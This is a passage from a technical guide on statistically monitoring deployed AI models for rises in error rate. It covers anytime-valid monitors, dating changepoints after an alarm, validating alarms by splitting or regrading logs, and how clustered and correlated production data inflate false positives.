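The same mathematics gives confidence sequences. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid at one sample size chosen in advance. As *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) points out, it loses this guarantee when the data determine when to stop. A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each day, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. These intervals are wider than ordinary ones, but a team can act on them at any time.

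### Monitors built for deployed models

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, applied these methods to deployed models. They argued that a monitor should ignore changes in the data that don't make the model worse, and should allow continuous checking without raising the false-alarm rate. Their test tracks the model's loss, such as its error rate, and the team sets a tolerance for how much that loss may rise. The test raises an alarm when a lower confidence limit on the average loss since monitoring began exceeds an upper confidence limit on the loss before deployment by more than the tolerance.

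This design needs labels, and people can grade only a few responses. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, add the verdicts of an automated grader and use the human labels to correct its bias. In its simplest form the estimate is

(grader's error rate on responses without human labels) + (human error rate − grader's error rate, both on responses with human labels).

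Suppose the grader marks 8% of the unlabelled responses as wrong. On the labelled responses, it marks 9% as wrong and people mark 6%, so it overcounts by 3 percentage points and the estimate is 8 − 3 = 5%. The estimate is unbiased however poor the grader is, as long as both sets of responses come from the same traffic. The method can also give the grader less weight when its verdicts agree poorly with people's, but that weight must come from earlier data.

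Zhang and colleagues tested this on a small language model, Qwen2-VL-2B, answering benchmark questions. Each time step supplied one labelled question and 15 unlabelled ones. From step 200 the stream included harder questions, and the average loss crossed the permitted limit at step 280. The new method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for human labels alone. Grader quality made a larger difference, with average alarm times ranging from step 509 for the weakest of five graders to step 450 for the strongest, GPT-4.1. In separate runs without a harmful change, the false-alarm rate stayed below the 15% target.

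Even the best of these alarms came 170 steps after the limit was crossed, and the main experiments allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm. At the usual 5%, the delays would be longer. But each step supplied only one label, so a team that audits 400 responses a day would collect 170 labels in less than a day.

*Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, a worked example in the documentation of the Python library glide, applies the method to a simulated customer-service assistant. Each week an automated grader judges 100 conversations, and people review 20 of them. The team wants an alarm if the hallucination rate, the share of conversations with invented information, exceeds 30%. In the first simulation, the true rate stays at 28% for 50 weeks. Computing a new confidence interval every week gives false alarms in weeks 11, 16, 21 and 50, while the anytime-valid monitor, set to a 70% confidence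 level, gives none.

In the second simulation, the rate climbs from 28% to 63% over 30 weeks. The weekly intervals raise their first alarm in week 10, before the climb begins, and the anytime-valid monitor does so in week 38. The simulation's settings imply that the true weekly rate passed 30% in week 18 and was about 55% by week 38, yet the tutorial presents the monitor's delay as reasonable for a trustworthy alarm.

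Much of that delay comes from monitoring the average since launch, which includes all the good early weeks. In this simulation, the true average didn't pass 30% until week 25. Zhang and colleagues chose the running average to detect lasting deterioration, and they contrast it with betting methods that test the current loss. A team that wants to catch a bad update within days should monitor the current rate, or divide its stake among starting days as described above.

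*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) takes a different approach, based on conformal p-values. The method scores how unusual each new observation is, for example by the size of the model's error, and ranks that score among the scores of earlier data. If the distribution hasn't changed, every rank is equally likely. A bettor can then wager that high or low ranks will become more common, and each result multiplies the stake by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5. Raising an alarm when the stake reaches 20 again limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to at most 5%.

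The standard version of this test detects any change in distribution, including harmless ones. In the WATCH paper's example, a model predicts the risk of sepsis, and an alarm would be pointless when the hospital begins to see more young adults, whose risk is easier to predict. WATCH gives more weight to earlier patients who resemble the current ones, so it can adapt to such a mild shift and raise an alarm only for changes that the weighting can't correct for. Prinster and colleagues have since corrected their theory, which originally omitted a key assumption, and say that the experimental results still stand.

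Other recent work extends the approach to different tasks:

- *CELEUS* (2026) uses e-processes to evaluate language models in rounds, so that an evaluator can stop as soon as the evidence is sufficient.
- *Differentially Private E-Values* (2025) tests whether a model's expected loss stays below a safety threshold while adding noise that protects individual users' data. In its experiment, the private test rejected soon after the change and closely matched the ordinary one.
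- *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) monitors credit-risk models, testing how well their predicted risks are calibrated. It also describes PITMonitor, an e-process that estimates the date of the change.

*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* recommends anytime-valid methods for monitoring risk decisions, but its own evaluation uses simple thresholds. The language-model results above come from benchmark questions and a simulator, so a team should test a monitor on its own past logs before relying on the reported delays.

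### Dating the change after an alarm

After a monitor raises an alarm, the team will want to know when the change happened so that they can look for a cause. Saha and Ramdas construct a confidence set for the date of the change. Their method works with any detector that the team can rerun on simulated data.

They first prove a limit on what such a set can achieve. Let T be the day of the change and τ the day of the alarm. A set confined to the days up to τ can contain T only if the alarm came on or after day T. For the set to contain T at least 90% of the time, the detector must have at least a 90% chance of reaching day T without an alarm. The same must hold for a model that never changes, because its data before day T follow the same distribution. Since T could be arbitrarily late, the detector must have at least a 90% chance of never raising an alarm on an unchanged model. No detector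 with a finite average run length meets this condition.

They instead guarantee that, among cases where the alarm was raised on or after the day of the change, the set contains the true day at least 90% of the time.

To build the set, the team tests every day t up to the alarm as a possible day of the change, using two e-processes:

1. The forward process starts at day t and grows if the following days look like data from before the change, which suggests that t is too early.
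2. The backward process starts at day t − 1, moves into the past, and grows if those days look like data from after the change, which suggests that t is too late.
3. Let Mₜ be the largest value that either process reaches. Day t stays in the set if Mₜ < 2/(α × rₜ), where α is 0.1 for a 90% set and rₜ is the chance that the detector would reach day t without an alarm if nothing changed. The team estimates rₜ by simulation.

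If t is the true day, each process has probability at most α × rₜ/2 of reaching the threshold, by Ville's inequality. The chance of wrongly excluding t is therefore at most α × rₜ. Dividing by rₜ, the chance that the detector is still running on day t, gives the bound of α.

The team must state in advance which error rates count as before the shift and which as after, and the two ranges can't overlap. For example, the rate might be at most 5.5% before and at least 6.5% after. A detector that looks for rises gives false alarms soonest when the rate before the shift is 5.5%, the highest in its range, so the team should estimate rₜ at that rate.

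The table shows results from their simulations for a change at observation 500 and a target coverage of 90%. In the first three rows, the mean rises by one standard deviation. The figures for coverage, set size and delay include only cases where the alarm came after the change.

| Data and assumptions | Coverage | Average size of the set | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal noise, both means known | 94% | 12 | 13 |
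| Normal noise, only ranges for the means known | 98% | 24 | 24 |
| Normal noise with 1% gross outliers | 95% | 14 | 14 |
| Dependent 0s and 1s, both distributions known | 91% | 24 | 35 |

In the running example, if each observation is one day's error rate, a rise of one standard deviation is 1.09 points. The alarm would come about two weeks after the change, and the set would contain about 12 possible days, enough to include several releases at a busy company. The version of the method described above requires independent observations. The last row uses a different version, which sets its thresholds by simulation.

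The conditional guarantee excludes runs in which the detector raises an alarm before the change. In another simulation, with a rise of half a standard deviation, conditional coverage was 92% for a change at observation 100 and 90% for one at 500. Counting false alarms as failures lowered coverage to 86% and 55%, respectively. Later changes also produce larger sets, because rₜ falls and the threshold rises. With the same detector, the average size grew from 13 for a change at observation 500 to 22 for one at 20,000.

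A narrow confidence set doesn't show that a change occurred. Its guarantee holds only if a true change came before the alarm, but the method also produces a set of dates after a false alarm. If a CUSUM detector and the confidence set use the same likelihood ratios, the set can't be empty, because it always contains the detector's best starting day. That day stays in the set because no run of days beginning on it favours the old rate and no run ending just before it favours the new one. A team that sees "between 2 and 9 June, with 90% confidence" on its dashboard could easily mistake this for confirmation of the alarm.

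The same applies to the size of the change. Saha and Ramdas also give a confidence interval for the mean after the change, which combines the intervals for every day in the set. In one simulation, the true new mean was 1, and the user had specified only that it was at least 0.75. The average interval ran from 0.75 to 2.23. The lower limit is the user's assumption, and the upper limit is high because a fast alarm leaves few observations from after the change.

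### Dating a change without specifying the distributions

Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection*, remove the need to specify ranges for the error rates before and after the change. They assume only that the observations before the change are exchangeable with each other, and likewise those after it. Hore and Ramdas's method for a completed log makes similar assumptions, but it requires a fixed number of observations. When the log's end point depends on the data, the observations are no longer exchangeable, even within the group before the change or the group after it.

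The new method replaces the likelihood ratios with bets on conformal ranks. If day t is too early, the days from t to the alarm mix old and new data, so the ranks drift as the new data arrive. A bettor who starts at day t can profit from this drift. A second bettor starts just before day t and works backwards, and can profit if day t is too late. The set keeps each day t for which neither bettor's stake grows too large. The team still needs rₜ, but if the detector also uses conformal ranks, the timing of its false alarms doesn't depend on the data's distribution, so the team can simulate them with any random numbers.

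Saha and Ramdas tested the method on a stream of handwritten digits that changed from 3s to 7s at observation 400. The 90% confidence set ran from 395 to 400. When the share of 7s rose only from 20% to 80%, the set ran from 396 to 407. In another test, red wines replaced white ones at observation 400, and the method computed only a lower limit for the changepoint, which was 387. The first 386 wines could therefore be treated as white with 90% confidence. A monitoring team could use such a limit to decide which past responses to recheck, if it has separate evidence that the alarm was real.

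These changes are far larger than a rise in error rate from 5% to 7%. Individual 0s and 1s would also cause the same problem with ties as in ART, so a team should use daily error rates or a grader's numerical scores.

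## Splitting the logs or collecting fresh data

A team can test whether an alarm was real by using audited requests that played no part in raising it. If the team picks the date of the shift from one set of responses and tests it on a separate, independent set, the ordinary p-value is valid. The team doesn't have to reconstruct its search, even if it retuned the detector ten times or scrolled through graphs until something looked wrong. It can get the second set by holding back some audits in advance, grading stored requests that it never graded, or waiting for new ones.

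### Holding back half of the audits

In the simplest design, the team randomly splits each day's 400 audited requests in half. The detector and the dashboard get 200, and nobody looks at the other 200 until there is a date to test. Each ten-day window in the test half then holds 2,000 requests instead of 4,000, so the standard error grows by a factor of the square root of two, from 0.487 to 0.689 points. If the test half shows the same rise as the whole log, z falls from 2.5 to 1.77 (p about 0.08) in the weak case, a rise of 1.22 points, and from 4.0 to 2.83 (p about 0.005) in the strong case, a rise of 1.95 points.

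These p-values need no correction. The team can halve them, to 0.04 and 0.002, if it decides in advance to test only for a change in the direction seen in the detection half. The test half also gives an unbiased estimate of the rise, which the detection half tends to exaggerate.

Splitting the logs weakens detection more than testing. A detector that reports a date when z reaches 3 would flag a true rise of 1.95 points at the right date about 84% of the time with all the audits, but 43% of the time with half of them. Jewell and colleagues' odd-even splitting also lost power at the detection stage. An uneven split helps one step but weakens the other. Using 80% of the audits for detection, rather than half, lowers the rise needed to reach z = 3 from 2.07 points to 1.63, but it increases the smallest significant rise in the test set from 1.35 points to 2.13.

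The team should split each day's requests between the detection half and the test half. If it assigned whole days, a fault that lasted one day would appear in only one half. The team also needs a rule about who may open the test half, and when. It can test several dates at one opening, with a Bonferroni correction, if they all came from the detection half. If the team thinks of another date after seeing the test half, it needs other data to test that date.

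### Keeping each user in one half

Randomly assigning requests to halves does not make the halves independent when one person's requests tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose that on 4 June a customer starts an automated job that the model always gets wrong, and that eight of each day's 400 audits come from it. About four land in each half, so both halves show a rise of about 1.9 points. The test half appears to confirm a general decline, but the same customer caused the rise in both halves.

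If the team splits by user, all eight audits land in the same half. That half rises by about 3.8 points and the other doesn't move, so the alarm fails its test. The software can make this split by applying a fixed hash function to each user's identifier and assigning the user by whether the result is odd or even, which keeps each person in the same half from day to day. Requests from one user are still related within a half, so the team has to calculate the standard error with users, not requests, as the independent units.

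If one customer is very large, the half containing it holds much more information than the other. Neufeld, Dharamshi and colleagues (2023), in *Data thinning for convolution-closed distributions*, simulated a similar problem in a regression with 42 observations, one of which contained most of the information, so any split left very little in one of the two sets. A company with one dominant customer would do better to analyse that customer separately. Splitting by user also can't help with a fault that affects all users on the same day, because the fault appears in both halves.

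### Why a team can split a day's errors but not a single answer

Data thinning, the subject of the same paper, is a general way to split one observation into two independent parts that add up to it. For a count of errors among a known number of responses, the first part is a draw from a hypergeometric distribution. If a day had 28 errors in 400 responses, this is like drawing 200 balls without replacement from an urn with 28 red balls and 372 white ones. The red balls drawn are the errors in the first part, and the red balls left in the urn are the errors in the second.

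Assigning the requests at random does this. A team that stores only daily totals can therefore split them too, but thinning a total achieves nothing once people have seen it, so the split works only if the detector and the dashboard have shown just the first part.

It may seem that the two parts can't be independent, since more errors in one leave fewer for the other. That would be true if the day's total were fixed, but the total also varies by chance. Let p be the error rate, and write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k items from n. The probability of a errors in the first part and b in the second is the probability of a + b errors that day, multiplied by the probability that the draw divides them this way:

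C(400, a+b) pᵃ⁺ᵇ (1 − p)⁴⁰⁰⁻ᵃ⁻ᵇ × C(200, a) C(200, b) / C(400, a+b).

The two C(400, a+b) terms cancel, which leaves

[C(200, a) pᵃ (1 − p)²⁰⁰⁻ᵃ] × [C(200, b) pᵇ (1 − p)²⁰⁰⁻ᵇ].

This is the product of two binomial probabilities, so the parts are independent. The team can make the draw without knowing p. The amount of information each part contains about the error rate is proportional to its number of requests.

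Thinning can't divide a single response graded right or wrong. Dharamshi, Neufeld and colleagues (2023) prove in *Generalized data thinning using sufficient statistics* that this holds for any single yes-or-no outcome, even if the two parts can be combined by any function and not just addition. Their definition of thinning includes ordinary sample splitting as a special case.

If a response that is wrong with probability p and right with probability 1 − p is split into two parts, the probability of any particular value of the first part is a linear function of p. The same holds for the second part and for any pair of values. If the parts were independent, the probability of a pair would be the product of the two separate probabilities. That product would be quadratic if both probabilities varied with p, so one of them must be constant. That part then has the same distribution whatever the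 error rate, and is useless for detecting or testing a change.

Each response must therefore go entirely to one half, which is easy with 400 a day. A team that has only daily rates, not the number of audits behind them, can thin them as normal variables by adding random noise, but it must know their standard deviation. If it assumes 1.09 percentage points and the true value is 1.5, the results in Neufeld and colleagues' thinning paper imply a correlation of 0.31 between two equal parts, so the test would partly reuse the data that raised the alarm.

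### Carving: using the detection half again

Splitting wastes some evidence. After the detection half has been used to choose 4 June, the size of the rise in that half is still some evidence of whether the change was real, but a test on the other half ignores it. Data carving, proposed by Fithian and colleagues, chooses the date from the detection half but tests it on the whole log, conditional on the detection half having led to that choice. It is strictly more powerful than splitting, according to Neufeld and colleagues' review, but it is harder to compute, and software for it is not readily available.

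In the running example, suppose each half of the log shows the same rise as the whole. Suppose also that the detector would have reported 4 June whenever the error rate in its half rose or fell by more than 1.02 points. The table compares the resulting p-values with those of the earlier tests.

| Test | Weak case | Strong case |
|---|---|---|
| Planned test on all the data | 0.012 | 0.00006 |
| Selective test, detector used all the data, cut-off at 1.02 points | 0.34 | 0.0017 |
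| Random split | 0.08 | 0.005 |
| Carving, same split | 0.07 | 0.0004 |

Carving barely helps in the weak case but makes the p-value in the strong case more than ten times smaller, because a rise far beyond the cut-off leaves plenty of unused evidence in the detection half. The comparison favors the split designs in one respect, since it ignores the extra false alarms their detector would raise. With half the data, chance alone produces a rise beyond 1.02 points about four times as often.

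For error counts, the team can use the shuffling test for carving by rerunning the detector on the detection half alone but comparing the windows using both halves. This requires a recorded detector, so after an informal search the team has to use the plain split.

### Fission: giving the detector blurred outcomes

Data fission divides an observation into two parts that are not independent. The analyst searches the first part, then tests the second using its distribution given the first. Because the test conditions on everything in the first part, the analyst can search that part in any way. Fission can also handle yes-or-no outcomes.

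For example, software could flip each audited label with a probability of 5% and pass only these altered labels to the detector. At an error rate of 5%, half of the responses marked wrong in the altered labels are truly wrong, compared with about 0.3% of those marked right. If the error rate did not change, these two shares are the same before and after 4 June. If it rose to 6.95%, the first share would rise to about 59%. The team can therefore use the true labels to compare the two windows separately for responses marked wrong and responses marked right, then combine the results.

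It is hard to control how much information each step gets. At an error rate of 5%, the altered labels contain about 45% of the information about the rate, close to an equal split. At a refusal rate of 0.1%, the same flipping leaves the detector with less than 2%, because almost every apparent refusal is a flipped label. Neufeld and colleagues describe this lack of control as a general drawback of fission, and add that the second part's distribution is often very hard to work with. Statisticians have used fission on binary data in logistic regression and in networks, but a monitoring team with hundreds of audits a day can get the same result more easily with a random split.

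### Orthogonalization: testing what the noise should have removed

Thinning and fission both require the analyst to know the type of distribution, and a wrong guess can invalidate the test. Dharamshi, Zou and Witten relax this in *Testing hypotheses via orthogonalization*. Their procedure for changepoints works as follows:

1. For each observation x, draw random noise w from a distribution that is symmetric around zero, and compute x + w and x − w.
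2. Run any detector on the values of x + w. The null hypothesis is that the mean was the same in the stretches just before and just after the reported date, up to the neighbouring changepoints.
3. Assume that the null hypothesis is true, and estimate the common mean from other observations in those stretches. Use it to calculate the value of x − w to expect, given x + w. Subtract this expected value from the actual x − w.
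4. Test whether the remainders after the reported date average zero.

If the mean didn't change, the remainders are uncorrelated with anything calculated from x + w, including the date the detector picked. If it did change, step 3 uses the wrong mean, and the remainders after the date are too high or too low. The method needs weaker assumptions than fission because it depends only on the expected value of x − w, not on its whole distribution.

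If the data are normally distributed and the added noise has the same variance, the expected value of x − w is the mean, whatever x + w was. The test then compares x − w across the two stretches, exactly as thinning would. For other distributions, the expected value depends on x + w, and a computer finds it by simulation.

The paper tests the procedure on series of 200, 500 and 1,000 observations whose noise has heavier tails than the normal distribution. Binary segmentation reported at most four changepoints, at least 30 observations apart. In 1,000 series of each length with no change, the test kept its false positive rate at the intended level. When the mean dropped by between 0.5 and 5 halfway through, power grew with the size of the drop and the length of the series. Power also grew with the amount of added noise, because adding noise to the detector's input leaves more information for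 the test. The power figures cover only the changepoints that the detector reported, so they exclude changes that the detector missed because of the noise.

The stated scope is independent observations that are continuous or counts, which includes daily error counts. The noise could be a random whole number from −7 to 7, which has about the same variance as the daily error count, 19. But the guarantee is approximate and improves as the sample grows, and two ten-day windows provide just 20 daily counts. Weekly or seasonal patterns would also break the assumption that days are independent draws from one distribution.

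The paper doesn't discuss yes-or-no outcomes. The same arithmetic works for them, but it amounts to splitting the responses at random. A team could score each correct response as 0 and each error as 1, then add −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. A sum of −1 can come only from a correct response and a sum of 2 only from an error, so the detector gets the true outcome of one response in three. Sums of 0 and 1 are equally likely for correct and wrong responses, so the other two-thirds of outcomes stay hidden from the detector, and the test uses only those. Orthogonalization is more useful when a team has a long series of daily figures with irregular noise, such as average response times, and no longer has the individual requests.

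### Grading stored requests after the alarm

All these designs use audits the team has already done, but most production requests never get graded. For example, a team that audits 400 of a product's 100,000 daily requests leaves 99.6% of them ungraded. After an alarm, the team can draw a new random sample from the same 20 days, grade it, and run an ordinary test.

This is a random split in which the team grades the test half only when it needs it. The detector can still use all 400 daily audits. Grading another 4,000 requests from each window restores the standard error to 0.487 points and gives the test about a 70% chance of confirming a true rise of 1.22 points. Grading 8,000 from each window instead raises that chance to about 93%. Grading this many requests is a lot of work for people but not for an automated grader.

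To use stored requests, the team must still have the prompts and responses, which its privacy rules may require it to delete. It should grade both windows with the same version of the grader, in random order, so that neither the date nor an update to the grader affects the grades. It should also exclude requests that users complained about, if those complaints led to the alarm. Stored requests come from the same days as the original audits, so anything else unusual about those days will affect both samples.

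### Waiting for new requests

New requests avoid even that problem, because they come from days that had no influence on the alarm. They test whether the error rate is above its old level now, which is a slightly different question. For the test to be valid, the team should set the metric, user group, baseline and number of audits before the first new result arrives.

The baseline should come from a long stretch before the alarm. The ten days just before the reported date make a poor baseline, since a detector looking for rises favours dates that follow an unusually good spell. With 150 earlier days, or 60,000 audits, the old error rate has a standard error of only 0.09 points and the team can treat it as known. If p₀ is the old rate and p₁ the rate that the team wants to detect, a two-sided test at the 5% level has 80% power when the number of new audits is

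n = (1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₁ − p₀)².

For a rise from 5% to 6.2%, this gives (0.427 + 0.203)² / 0.012², or about 2,750 audits, which takes a week at 400 a day. The team can write down the rule that 160 or more errors in those 2,750 responses would confirm the rise. An unchanged model would make about 138. If the team also had to measure the baseline again, it would need about 5,800 audits for each of the two error rates.

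| True rise from 5% | Audits for 80% power | Days at 400 a day | Audits for 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 15,300 | 38 | 20,700 |
| 1.2 points | 2,750 | 7 | 3,760 |
| 1.95 points | 1,080 | 3 | 1,490 |
| 3 points | 480 | 1 to 2 | 670 |

The team should choose a sample size large enough to detect the smallest rise it would act on, because the rise on the dashboard is probably exaggerated. If it collects 2,750 audits because the dashboard showed a rise of 1.2 points, but the true rise is 0.8, the test will miss it about half the time. A team that wants to check the results every day and stop early should use an e-process instead of a test with a fixed sample size.

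### What waiting costs

While the team waits for fresh data, users keep getting answers from the suspect model. At 100,000 requests a day, a true rise of 1.2 percentage points means 1,200 extra wrong answers a day, or 8,400 a week. The team can reduce the harm by grading faster. At 1,375 audits a day, it would finish the 2,750 it needs in two days, though those two days may not be typical of the week.

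Rolling back the update protects users but stops the team from collecting more data about it. The error rate after a rollback is also easy to misread. Suppose the weak case was a false alarm, with 6.2% errors in the flagged ten days and a true rate of 5% throughout. The error rate over the next ten days will probably be near 5% whatever the team does, so a rollback will seem to have lowered it by about 1.2 points even though the update never raised it.

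A partial rollback avoids both problems. If the suspect version keeps serving a random 5% of traffic, it handles 5,000 requests a day, which is more than enough to audit, and the expected number of extra wrong answers falls from 1,200 a day to 60. The team could also replay the same prompts through both versions, which exposes no users to the extra errors.

Some faults end before new data can confirm them. Anthropic's instruction to keep answers short was live for four days in April 2026. If an alarm had come on the second day, a week of new audits would have covered two days with the instruction and five without it. An average rise of 1.2 points while the instruction was live would have shrunk to about 0.34 points over the week, and the test would almost certainly have missed it. A negative result on new requests means the team has no good evidence of a raised error rate now, but the alarm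 may still have been correct about last week, and the team can check that only with stored requests.

### Comparing the routes

Neufeld and colleagues compared several of these approaches in a simulation of regression trees with 200 observations each. Full conditioning, the approach behind the selective test, found the true regions most accurately but again gave extremely wide confidence intervals when the signal was weak. With sample splitting, the intervals did not narrow as the signal grew stronger, and a selected region was occasionally left with no test data. The best compromise was to add a little noise before the search, as Hyun and colleagues did for changepoints, and then test on all the data. This method gave narrower intervals than splitting or thinning for equally accurate selection. Like carving, this method needs a formula or a simulation for each type of search.

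The table sets these methods beside the tests that use the detector's own data.

| Route | What the team must record | What it loses | When it suits a live system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective test | The detector's exact algorithm and settings, and the stretch of log it scanned | The evidence in the detection itself, which is most of it after a narrow alarm | Periodic reviews of a finished log, when the shift is large |
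| TUNE | Metric, user group and window length | Power, and any guarantee about the particular date chosen | Someone picked the date by eye and no unused data exist |
| Random split | Which half each request or user belongs to, and who has seen the test half | Half the data at each step | Labels that nobody can collect later, such as user ratings |
| Carving | The split, and the detector's exact algorithm | Freedom to search informally, and computing time | A split log with a fixed, automated detector |
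| Fission | The altered labels and the flipping probability | Control over how much information each step gets | Too few audits to split, and an informal search |
| Orthogonalization | The noise added to each value | Exactness in short series | Long series of daily figures without request-level records |
| Grading stored requests | Prompts, responses and the grader's version | Money for grading | Most alarms, including those after a rollback or a brief fault |
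| Waiting for new requests | A plan fixed before the first new result | Time, and users' exposure to the fault | Lasting shifts that do little harm while the team waits |

Grading a second sample after the alarm is the best default for a team that can store the model's responses. It requires no statistics beyond a test of two proportions, and the team can decide how much certainty it needs after seeing how serious the alarm looks, as long as it sets the sample size before grading begins.

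## What production logs do to the assumptions

The p-values in the running example depend on a standard error of 0.487 points for the difference between two ten-day windows. Its calculation assumes that the 8,000 audited responses are independent and that the true error rate is flat except for jumps. Real logs violate both assumptions, usually in ways that make the true standard error larger. The detector then reports more false changepoints, and a test that still uses 0.487 confirms too many of them.

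### Several requests from the same user

Responses to one user tend to be right or wrong together, because people keep asking about the same topic or sending the same kind of file. If a user accounts for m audited responses, each with variance v, and every pair has correlation ρ (rho), the variance of the user's error count is

mv + m(m − 1)ρv = mv × (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Survey statisticians call the last factor the design effect. With 20 audited requests per user and a correlation of 0.05, it is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95. Under this small correlation, if one response to a user is wrong, the chance that another is wrong rises only from 5% to 9.75%. Yet 400 audits provide only as much information as about 205 independent ones.

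The standard error grows by a factor of √1.95, or 1.40, from 0.487 to 0.680 points. A planned test that still uses 0.487 gives a false positive 16% of the time. If each user's requests all fall on one day, the daily rates stay independent of each other, and the only change the selective test needs is a larger daily standard deviation, 1.52 points instead of 1.09. With the detector's cut-off still at 1.02 points, the selective p-value goes from 0.0017 to 0.03 in the strong case (a rise of 1.95 points) and from 0.34 to 0.55 in the weak case (a rise of 1.22 points).

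The design effect depends on how many of each user's requests the team audits. A team that grades whole conversations can easily audit 20 requests from one user. A team that draws 400 single requests at random from 100,000 will rarely pick the same ordinary user twice, and even if every user sends 20 requests a day, the design effect is only 1.004. But a large customer with a tenth of the traffic supplies about 40 audits a day. When audit counts differ between users, m in the formula becomes the sum of the squared audit counts divided by the total number of audits. If 200 users have one audit each and five users have 40 each, m is 20.5, although the average user has fewer than two audits.

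To check for clustering, the team can calculate the standard error of a window's error rate with users as the units:

√(sum over users of (eᵢ − r × mᵢ)²) / M,

where user i has eᵢ errors in mᵢ audits, r is the window's error rate and M is its number of audits. If the result is clearly larger than √(r(1 − r)/M), the responses are clustered.

Clustering also affects the tests that don't use a normal distribution. The shuffling test assumes that all 8,000 outcomes are exchangeable, so the team should group each user's responses by day and shuffle these groups between days. In live monitoring, a bet on 7% that is fair at an error rate of 5% gains 2% on average after a wrong response to the same user. The team should instead bet once per user, on the share of that user's responses that are wrong.

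### Shocks that affect a whole day

Neither a split log nor a second sample of stored requests protects against an outage that affects every user on the same day. Suppose the model's search tool fails on 6 June, and the error rate reaches 25% for that day. In every sample, this adds two points to the average for the ten days after 4 June. Each test correctly detects a difference between the two windows, but the rise lasted one day and the update didn't cause it.

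Small daily changes in the true error rate are harder to spot, but they cause too many false positives when a team compares two windows with an ordinary test of two proportions. Grading more requests makes the problem worse, because it reduces the standard error that the test uses but not the variation between days. If the true rate varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points, the false positive rate is 11% with 4,000 graded requests in each window, 17% with 8,000 and 44% with 40,000, even for a date fixed in advance.

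The team can measure this variation by comparing the scatter of the daily rates with the 1.09 points that the binomial formula predicts. If the formula holds, the ratio of observed to predicted variance over 150 quiet days should be close to 1, and a ratio above about 1.23 is unlikely to be chance. A standard error based on the observed scatter accounts for both daily shocks and clustering within days.

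Even with the right standard error, a second sample from the same days isn't independent of the alarm, because the detector flagged those days partly because shocks had raised their error rates. The team can run the selective test on the daily rates with the larger standard deviation, or wait for new days. It may also exclude days with a recorded outage, if it chooses them from the incident log without looking at the error rates.

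### Correlation from one day to the next

Users return, automated jobs send the same request every morning, and a fault that starts on Monday may last until Wednesday. As a result, days with high error rates tend to cluster. The simplest model of this is a first-order autoregressive process, or AR(1), in which the correlation between two days' error rates shrinks by the same factor for each extra day separating them. If the correlation is 0.3 between neighbouring days, it is 0.09 between days two apart and 0.027 between days three apart.

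The standard error of a mean over a long window then grows by a factof √(1.3/0.7) = 1.36. The standard error of the difference between two adjacent ten-day windows grows slightly less, by a factor of 1.29 to 0.630 points, because the error rates on days on either side of the boundary are positively correlated and their fluctuations partly cancel.

The usual estimate of the daily standard deviation adds a second error. In their supplement, Jewell and colleagues estimate σ from the differences between neighbouring observations:

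σ ≈ (median distance of the differences from their own median) / (0.6745 × √2).

Like the local variance formula for error counts, this estimate of σ handles jumps well but is too low when days are positively correlated, because neighbouring days then differ less. With a correlation of 0.3 between neighbouring days, the variance of their difference is 2σ²(1 − 0.3), so the estimate is √0.7 = 0.84 times the true σ. Together, the two errors make the standard error too small by a factor of about 1.6 (1.36/0.84) for long windows and 1.55 for the ten-day windows. A planned test at the 5% level then gives a false positive about 20% of the time.

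The table shows the running example with the correct standard error in each case, keeping the cut-off at 1.02 points.

| Dependence in the log | Standard error | Smallest significant rise, planned test | Selective p, weak case | Selective p, strong case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.487 points | 0.96 points | 0.34 | 0.0017 |
| Day-to-day correlation of 0.3 | 0.630 points | 1.23 points | 0.50 | 0.019 |
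| 20 audits per user, correlation of 0.05 | 0.680 points | 1.33 points | 0.55 | 0.03 |
| Both | 0.880 points | 1.72 points | 0.67 | 0.11 |

With both kinds of dependence, even the strong case is no longer significant.

In simulations with AR(1) noise, *A communication-efficient, online changepoint detection method for monitoring distributed sensor networks* (2024) finds that its live monitor always raises an alarm if it ignores the correlation between days. A version based on the long-run variance, which adds those correlations to the ordinary variance, keeps reasonable detection power when the change isn't small and the correlation isn't large. *A General U-Statistic Framework for High-Dimensional Multiple Change-Point Analysis* (2026) also simulates AR(1) noise, testing a non-selective method at correlations of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The method's coverage stays reasonably close to the target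 when the correlation is mild and becomes less stable as the correlation grows.

### A selective test for correlated days

Jewell and colleagues describe independent, identically distributed normal errors as critical to their proof, because these make the shift independent of the remainder of the log. If the days are correlated but the team knows the correlations, it can restore that independence by defining the remainder differently.

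Let Σ (capital sigma) be the covariance matrix of the 200 daily rates, a table whose entry for days s and t is the covariance between their rates. The shift is still ν·y, but its variance is now

V = νᵀΣν,

which means the sum of νₛ × νₜ × Σₛₜ over all pairs of days. Define a vector c = Σν/V, and let the remainder be y − c(ν·y). The covariance between the remainder and the shift is

Σν − cV = Σν − Σν = 0.

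The two are therefore independent again, and the rest of the argument works as before. The perturbed series is

y′(φ) = y + c(φ − ν·y),

and the selective p-value is

p = P(|φ| ≥ |ν·y|, given that φ is in S),

where S is the truncation region, as before, and φ is now normal with mean zero and variance V. If the days are independent and have equal variance, c equals ν/‖ν‖² and these formulas reduce to the earlier ones.

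Correlation between days changes how much each day's error rate moves when the team varies the shift. Without correlation, a shift one point larger raises every day in the later window by half a point. With a day-to-day correlation of 0.3, it raises the first day of that window by 0.30 points and the days in the middle by 0.55. It also raises the first day after the window by 0.13 points, because a high rate in the window usually comes with a high rate just after it. The earlier window moves in the same way but downward.

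Each daily rate in y′(φ) is still a linear function of φ, so the search for binary segmentation's intervals works as before. For other detectors, the simplest approximation is to rerun the detector for shifts from −4 to 4 points in steps of 0.01, which takes 801 runs. The detector can ignore the correlation. It will then report more false changepoints, but each one's p-value will still be valid if Σ is right.

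### Why the correlations are hard to estimate

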